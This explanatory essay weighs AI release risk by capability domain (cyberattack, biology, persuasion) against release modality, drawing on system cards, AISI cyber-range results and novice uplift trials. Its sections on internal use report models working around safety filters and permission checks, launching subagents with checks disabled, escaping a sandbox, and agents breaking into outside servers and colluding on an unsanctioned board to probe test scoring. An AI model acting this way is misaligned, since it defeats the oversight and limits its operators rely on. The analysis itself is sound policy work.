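# Judging the risk of an AI release by what the model helps with and how users reach it

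## Why one model can be acceptable under one form of release and not under another

After training an AI model, a developer must decide whether to release it, to whom, and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. Developers have more options than the "open" and "closed" categories used in most public debate, and the same model can be much riskier under one option than under another.

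The developer has to consider together what the model could help people do and who could use it, under what control. A model that finds security flaws in software is a useful tool if only the people who maintain that software can use it, but a concern if anyone can run it unobserved. A model that writes birthday poems doesn't need restricted access.

Anthropic, for example, released one model under two names on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those protections, and only vetted individuals and organisations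 can use it directly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split. Other enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.1 only through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review.

Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the model to the public with filters to block that kind of help, and accepted that they would also block some harmless requests. Whether this was the right decision depends on how well the filters work, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

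### Basic terms

A *capability domain* is a field of activity in which a model gives people useful help, such as software security or virology. A model can be good in one domain and poor in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls models' abilities "jagged". An assessor therefore has to look at each domain separately.

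*Dual use* means that the same ability serves good and bad ends. A lesson in lock-picking, for example, helps both locksmiths and burglars. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) adds a second level of dual use, specific to software, in which someone can modify an AI system designed only for harmless purposes to serve harmful ones. A developer therefore has to consider both what users could do with the model and what they could turn it into.

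*Uplift* is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. To take a harmless example, if a beginner's bread rises one time in five without a recipe and three times in five with one, the recipe gives an uplift of 40 percentage points. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. A model may know a lot about a subject and still give little uplift if a search engine would do nearly as well.

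*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use. AI developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and ban accounts. They can also send requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, did with certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some safeguards are built into the model, and others are procedures around it. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool.

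*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond that from the models and tools people already have. If a town already has five shops selling crowbars, a sixth probably adds little to the burglary rate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much models with public weights add to the risk of intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. It surveys seven kinds of misuse and finds that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk for most of them. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning the situation without the release, and assessors disagree about which baseline to use. When NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defined marginal risk in 2024, it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

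### From internal use to open weights

A *release modality* is the way users reach a model. In order from the tightest control to the loosest, the main ones are:

1. Internal use only. The developer's own staff run the model and nobody outside can send it a request. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists.
2. Named partners. The developer chooses a short list of organisations and gives them access. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to offer Claude Mythos 5 in this way to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.
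3. Verified access. People and organisations apply, and the developer checks who they are and what they want to do before it admits them to a more capable or less restricted version on its servers. Developers also call this trusted access.
4. Public API. Any customer can use a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter, log and revoke use. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another; a public chat website leaves the developer with much the same controls.
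5. Open weights. The developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot call the copies back, which is one of five properties by which Kapoor and colleagues distinguish open models from closed ones.

"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights don't publish the training code or data, and some attach licence conditions.

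Some developers also let public API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that the customised model produces the desired style and content more reliably. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the customer has changed the model, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can undo safety training in closed models as well as in open ones. An assessor who reads "public API" on a release plan should therefore ask whether it includes fine-tuning. OpenAI is phasing this option out. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can begin no new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

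Restricting access to a model gives up benefits in every domain and in some domains barely reduces risk, so it would be a mistake to treat the tightest form of release as the responsible default. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and open weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries study and adapt models they could never build. Hospitals can run these models without sending patient data to anyone, and outside researchers can look for flaws the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

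### How staged and controlled release began

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications, and it published a much smaller version instead. Over the next nine months it released the model in four sizes, from smallest to largest, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Larger language models from other developers appeared before the last stage, but OpenAI still published the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

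Staged release gives researchers time to study a model, but it does not select who eventually gets it. By the end of 2019, anyone could get the full GPT-2, whatever their intentions. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and gave approved users access through an API. Developers also needed approval to build applications on the model. OpenAI's motives were partly commercial, but it also feared uses such as mass-produced disinformation. In 2022, Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, described this as an early example of what he named structured access, in which the developer limits what users can do with the model and prevents them from escaping those limits by altering or rebuilding it.

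His argument starts from the fact that model weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool, and limit what they use it for, without giving them the information. He thinks publishing only part of the information is a poor way to control use, because no amount of it enables the good uses without enabling some of the bad ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

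Critics object that structured access leaves much power with the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. That answer is fair in principle, but four years later Anthropic itself decides who gets Mythos 5.1 through its own verification programmes.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open with all components published. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, looked at systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for anyone to control. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly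 because it describes a timetable more than a kind of access, and GPT-2 moved along the scale during 2019.

Solaiman also treats gating, the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with several kinds of access. Gating works much better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one. A form of release limits risk only as long as the developer can maintain it. When Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion to users in 2022, it planned to host the model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

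### What an assessor would ask

The table covers three domains under each of three modalities. The cells contain questions because the answers depend on the particular model and on what other models people can already get.

| Domain | Verified access | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General writing | Would identity checks prevent enough harm to justify the nuisance to ordinary users? | Could the developer spot and ban someone who produces scam messages in bulk? | Would a spammer gain anything over the models already free to download? |
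| Software security | Do the applicants really defend the systems they name, and could someone steal or share their accounts? | Can filters tell a programmer checking her own code from an intruder studying someone else's? | Could defenders fix the flaws before attackers, running the model unwatched, make use of them? |
| Virology | Does the applicant work in a laboratory with a legitimate reason to ask? | Could a novice collect dangerous instructions through many requests that each look harmless? | With the refusals stripped out, how far could the model take a person who has no laboratory training? |

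Under verified access, the assessor mostly asks about the people using the model. Under a public API, the assessor asks about requests and patterns of use, since the developer knows little about the customers but can still see what they type. Once the weights are public, the developer sees neither the users nor their requests, and the assessor has to ask what attackers already have, how fast defenders can respond, and how much skill the task demands beyond what the model supplies. A favourable finding for one form of release therefore does not carry over to another. Evidence that filters catch nearly all dangerous virology requests is a good reason to offer a model through an API, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

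### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Most of the literature on release concerns people who set out to do harm. Kapoor and colleagues limit their analysis of marginal risk to intentional misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares harm under different release conditions and applies its formula to "misuse domains". Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, and from systemic risks such as labour market disruption.

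A model's own conduct can cause harm even when no user intends any, so keeping the model inside the company does not remove the risk. The company's staff still give it files, tools and permissions. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. In a separate test, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low"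 to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Vetting customers does little to reduce this kind of risk. The risk depends more on which systems the model can access, what it may do there without asking, and whether anyone is monitoring it. The form of release still matters because it determines who can fix a flaw. A developer that hosts its model can correct it for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues note that those who build products on open weights inherit the model's flaws. The original developer cannot make them install a fix.

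## How the domain of assistance changes the risk

Suppose one model is very good at breaking into computer networks and another is equally good at explaining virology. Even if a developer released both in the same form, they would pose different risks. Far more people try to break into networks than try to make biological weapons, but one successful attack with a contagious disease could do much more damage. Five properties of a domain account for most of these differences.

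### Five properties of a domain

The number of people who would attempt the harm matters because it multiplies the other risk factors. Cyberattacks are common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Many more presumably go unreported. With so many attempts, even a small rise in the average attacker's chances of success produces many extra break-ins. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a reliable yearly figure for attempts. A model that could help with one might be on sale for years without anyone misusing it, so the developer could learn very little from its clean record.

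AI helps an attacker most at the step where attackers usually fail. Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so a model can carry out those steps itself. A biological attack also needs materials, equipment and people with hands-on skill, and a model can only describe the physical work.

The worst outcome can matter more than the typical one. Victims of most cyberattacks lose money and time, but an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people. A contagious pathogen could keep spreading after the attacker stopped, so the damage would have no obvious upper limit.

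Domains also differ in how fast defenders can use the same capability. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a fix to every customer over the internet, and the model that found the flaw can help write the fix. Defenders against a new disease need tests, drugs and vaccines, which take longer to develop. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome.

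The last property is how closely legitimate work resembles an attack. A tester hired to probe a bank's network does much the same things as an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the tester. This resemblance makes it harder to prevent attacks without blocking legitimate work, though it doesn't make the attacks themselves more harmful. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Biology has some of this problem, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, but most biologists can do their jobs without asking how to make a pathogen more harmful.

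### Success as a chain of stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success, and the harm per success. AI help most directly changes the probability of success, which needs to be modeled separately.

A serious attack usually has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. The overall probability is then the product of the stage probabilities:

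P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through that stage for someone who has got through all the earlier ones. Risk analysts call this an AND gate. Sometimes a stage has several routes that can replace each other, and then the attacker fails only if every route fails. If the routes fail independently and have success probabilities r₁ to rₖ, the probability for the stage is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ)

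This is an OR gate.

The table applies the AND gate to a six-stage biological attack, using made-up numbers. In the middle column, a model helps only with information, and in the last column, it makes every stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

| Stage | No model | Strong help with information | Slight help everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and understand the information | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
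| Obtain materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Set up a workplace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Do the laboratory work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Notice and correct mistakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Use the result before anyone intervenes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All six | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 0.0038 (1 in 266) |

Raising the information stage from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the overall chance of success, but only to 1 in 500, because the physical stages are as hard as before. Perfect information would raise it only to 1 in 400. A trained scientist, who might start at 0.8 on information, would gain almost nothing from this kind of help.

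That reading is less reassuring if many people try. One person's chance of success is only 1 in 500, but with a hundred people trying, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.05 to 0.2, and each might be a catastrophe. The last column is also worse than the middle one, although no single stage in it changes dramatically. An assessor who looks only for a large effect at one stage could miss a model that helps a little at every stage.

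Multiplying the probabilities in such a table gives an exact result only if each one describes people who have already passed the earlier stages. A researcher who measures every stage on a fresh group of beginners and multiplies the results will understate the danger, because the few who can do the laboratory work are probably also good at spotting their own mistakes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same chain for cyberattacks and states that it ignores correlation between stages and gives attackers of every skill level the same probabilities.

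OR gates are common in cyberattacks. According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. If each route had a 10% chance of working (again a made-up number), an attacker who tried all four would get in 34% of the time. Closing one route completely would only reduce that to 27%. If a model instead raised one route's chance of working from 10% to 40%, the attacker's overall chance would rise to 56%.

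### Cyberattack: simulated company networks

The best public evidence on how far models can get through a whole attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a connection to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in from outside.

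Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Later models and versions have gone further.

| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 steps out of 32, no complete run |
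| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 complete runs out of 10, average of 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 complete runs out of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 complete runs out of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 complete runs out of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No complete run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Success in all 11 runs that were not cut short |
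| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Success in all 12 runs |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. No model had before finished Cooling Tower, a second range focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. By summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

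With ten runs per model, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. Even a real difference may reflect only a small gain in reliability. Under the chain model, if all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six. That small gain doubles the number of complete attacks, so a model that keeps failing near the end may be closer to success than one would guess from its record.

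The Last Ones is also an easy target because it has no defensive software, nobody monitors it, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research domain, and AISI neither planted a route through the network nor told them how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models solved it in every completed run. The range had taken five months to build, and according to The Jakarta Post's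 *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), they solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the cost would deter few attackers.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no security team, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though they still had no passwords. AISI described this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results provide much evidence about the middle of the attack chain but little about getting in or staying hidden.

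AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better software around the model or human guidance could all improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation, reached a more cautious conclusion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every task in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. But it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. "Hardened" probably means different things in the two evaluations. Their results are also compatible if avoiding detection is now the stage of an attack where the model is weak, because Zero Energy had no people looking for intruders.

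Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also warned that the test does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This possibility matters more to a developer, because attackers will look for badly defended targets.

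### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, so people disagree about which side stronger models will favour.

AI may help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, for three reasons. An attacker needs only one open route into a system, while the defender has to close them all. Attackers can also tolerate failure. A criminal whose tool breaks into one network in a hundred can try a thousand and get into about ten, but a hospital can't use a repair tool that crashes one system in a hundred. Finally, a model can find a flaw in minutes or hours, while fixing it may mean stopping a production line or replacing a machine whose manufacturer no longer exists.

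Recent incidents fit this account. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded several break-ins since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous testing tools of the kind defenders use to check their own systems. Some of these tools are free for anyone to download. The attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, such as weak passwords, rather than new ones, but did so much faster than before. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says more generally that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In a calculation of expected harm, this means more attempts as well as more effective ones.

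Defenders have advantages too. They can read their own source code and configuration, and they don't have to hide. A repair also lasts, and a software company can make it once for all its customers. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

Defenders may also get the best models first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cyber capability, whereas the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap is larger for some of the hardest work. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on developing exploits,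 which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20 out of 41. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

Both sides of this argument seem right, but about different organisations. These models will probably make a company safer if it knows what it has connected to the internet and installs security fixes within hours, as the NCSC now advises. They will leave the many companies with old equipment and no security staff worse off. "Defenders can use it too" is therefore a weak argument for a release unless the developer can name the defenders and show that they will have the time and staff to act before attackers catch up.

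### Biology: a laboratory trial with novices

Large language models (LLMs) do well on written biology tests, but a person who receives good instructions may still fail to follow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, including YouTube, and one could also use the best LLMs that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

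The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was one researchers commonly use to carry genes. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

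Only four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The results on individual tasks look a little better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that a person with LLMs would be about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

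People with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had no way to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Much of the skill seems to be the kind people learn by watching someone.

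The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who could recognise a wrong answer. The laboratory and materials were already provided, so the trial didn't test whether models help people obtain them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

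It also bears on the compounding in the invented example. If three tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chain model predicts a 2.7-fold gain in the chance of succeeding at all three. The researchers' pooled estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains did not visibly multiply, but only nine people finished, which is far too few to settle the question.

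The effect is much larger on purely digital work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

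Together, the two studies roughly match the middle column of the invented table, with a large gain in information and a small, uncertain gain in laboratory work. Multiplying the information stage by 4.16 and the laboratory stage by 1.4 would raise the invented total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 340. This calculation is only an illustration, because accuracy on a set of questions is not the same as the chance of completing a stage.

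*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also finds the evidence mixed and stronger for digital analysis than for physical work. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published yet, which is a serious gap. Anthropic judged that the model behind Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. That model is more than a year newer than most of those in the earlier trial, so the trial can neither confirm nor refute this judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considered the biological evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold, which seems right.

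### Chat models and biological design tools

"AI in biology" covers two different kinds of system. One is the chat model, which answers questions in ordinary language. It can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed and analyze a photograph of the result, so it mainly helps people who have less knowledge than it can provide.

Biological design tools work with biological data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. The best-known related tool, AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein, and others propose new proteins with a property the user wants. A skilled team could use a promising sequence to make something that does not exist in nature, but someone who has never worked in a laboratory can do very little with it.

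A chat model mostly raises the probability that an unskilled person succeeds with something already known. A design tool could instead raise the harm each success causes, by making a pathogen spread more easily or escape existing vaccines, but for a much smaller number of people who could already do the physical work. The September review lists predicting how easily a pathogen spreads and causes disease among its concerns. Evidence that novices gain little from chat models doesn't address that concern.

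The available safeguards also depend on the domain. A chat model can refuse a request that states a harmful purpose, but a biological design tool may receive only a sequence and a target value, and the same calculation may serve a vaccine or a weapon. For these tools, developers can leave dangerous data out of training or screen users, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying.

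The division is becoming less clear because a chat model can now operate other software for its user. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems that combine a language model with specialised biological training and make fewer of the sequence errors that held back their participants. The review also raises the possibility of AI-run automated laboratories. These could ease the laboratory stage, which would matter a great deal in the chain model. In the invented example, increasing that stage from 0.1 to 0.8 after the information stage has improved would raise the total from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 60.

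### Persuasion

Persuasion involves almost no physical steps. The model's text is the finished product, so a person who wants to spread propaganda or run a scam only has to get it to an audience.

Persuasion is easier to test than laboratory skill because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after they talk with a model. Hong and colleagues mention trials of political persuasion as a precedent for their own, and experiments of this kind have found that language models can change people's minds. These experiments do not show that an AI campaign could swing an election, since a campaign also has to get people to listen and has to compete with opponents who may have the same tools.

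When a model helps with persuasion, most individual successes do little harm. The concern is the combined harm of many successes, or a few serious ones, such as persuading an official to hand over money or secrets. Defenders cannot patch people's susceptibility to persuasion as they would patch a software flaw. Filters also cannot easily separate good persuasion from bad, since a charity appeal and a fraudulent one may differ only in where the money goes.

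### The domains compared

The table compares the domains on the five properties. Most entries are judgements, and those on design tools have the least evidence. Automated AI research has no column because it isn't tied to one way of causing harm.

| Property | Cyberattack | Biology: chat models | Biology: design tools | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who would attempt the harm | Very many, and they attack constantly | Very few, with no reliable count | Fewer still, because users need laboratory skill | Very many, including states and fraudsters |
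| Steps that AI makes easier | Most digital steps; evasion has improved least | Information and planning; a small, uncertain gain at the bench | Design of new proteins or sequences | Nearly all, except reaching an audience |
| Worst outcome | Failure of essential services, with some deaths | An epidemic from a known pathogen | An epidemic from a pathogen worse than known ones | Large-scale fraud or political manipulation |
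| Speed of defence | Hours to days for well-run organisations, years for neglected systems | Months for vaccines, less for tests | Months or longer if existing vaccines fail | Slow, with no equivalent of a patch |
| Resemblance to legitimate work | Very close | Partial; close in research on dangerous pathogens | Close, and requests may state no purpose | Very close |

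## How the release modality changes the risk

The domain largely determines how many people would attempt a harm and which steps a model would make easier for them. The release modality determines how many of those people get the model, and whether the developer can notice what they are doing and stop them. The table compares the modalities on five questions, assuming the developer uses all the controls it has.

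| Modality | Who can use the model | Which safeguards hold | What the developer sees | What it can take back | How the capability can leak further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff, and the agents they run | All of them, unless staff switch some off for testing | Everything it chooses to log | Everything, at once | Theft of the weights; agents that reach outside systems; the model's work on later models |
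| Named partners | A few organisations it has chosen | Contracts, monitoring and any filters left on | Which partner is asking, and usually what | One partner's access, or everyone's | Careless or dishonest staff at a partner |
| Verified access | Applicants who pass its checks | Identity checks, monitoring and bans, often with looser filters | Who is asking, and usually what | Single accounts, or the whole service | False applications; shared or stolen accounts |
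| Public API | Any customer | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Requests, but often not the person behind them | Accounts, features or the whole model | Banned users who return under new names; rivals who train their own models on its answers |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented | Gaps in the model's knowledge, up to a point | Download counts and whatever users publish | Its own download page, but no existing copies | Unlimited copying and modification |

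The biggest change comes between a public API and open weights. Before the weights are public, the number of users may grow from hundreds to millions, but the developer can still apply filters, see requests and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes all three controls at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats this as the point where release becomes irreversible, which makes every earlier check more important.

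The other modalities are harder to rank by risk. There are fewer named partners and verified users than public customers, but they often get a version with fewer filters, so the developer relies more on having chosen the right people. One stolen password at a vetted company could do more damage than one bad customer on the public version. Whether the total risk is lower than with public access depends on how well the developer checks users.

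### Internal use

Even a model that only staff use can reach systems outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers, with no customer involved. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

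Restricting a model to internal use also does not contain the risk from automated AI research. A developer can have its models write training code, propose experiments, run them and judge the results, all on its own computers. If the company decided that a model was too capable to sell, it would still have good reason to use it for research, and perhaps more.

Using models to develop their successors could cause harm in two ways. Faster research may produce the next model before staff have worked out how to control the current one. Models can also make mistakes in the data, code or tests for their successors, which the company may then release to millions of people. There is much less evidence about either danger than about misuse, so the case for both rests mainly on reasoning. If that reasoning is right, output filters and identity checks would hardly help. The developer would have to limit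 what models can change without a person's approval and have someone check their work.

Outsiders are also least able to help while a model is used only internally. Customers may complain about a flaw in a public model, or researchers may publish it, but only staff can find flaws in an internal one. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters, while most defenders would have no access to it.

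Internal use still has a large advantage over every other option because the developer can change its mind. It can release the model next month if the tests go well.

### Hosted access

A developer that hosts its model can discover misuse and respond to it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests went through its own systems. If the same people had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

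Hosting also lets a developer undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chat models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar flaw in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies people already had.

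A developer can offer a hosted model in one domain and withhold it in another. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not give general users access to protein design and some other research biology in its most capable model. Anthropic can widen or narrow that restriction later without training a new model.

Not every developer uses these controls well. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from 10 major developers. The test includes biology requests that a model should refuse, at least when they come from the general public. The highest and lowest refusal rates on these requests differed by more than 90 percentage points. A model behind a public API can therefore refuse nearly all such requests or answer nearly all of them.

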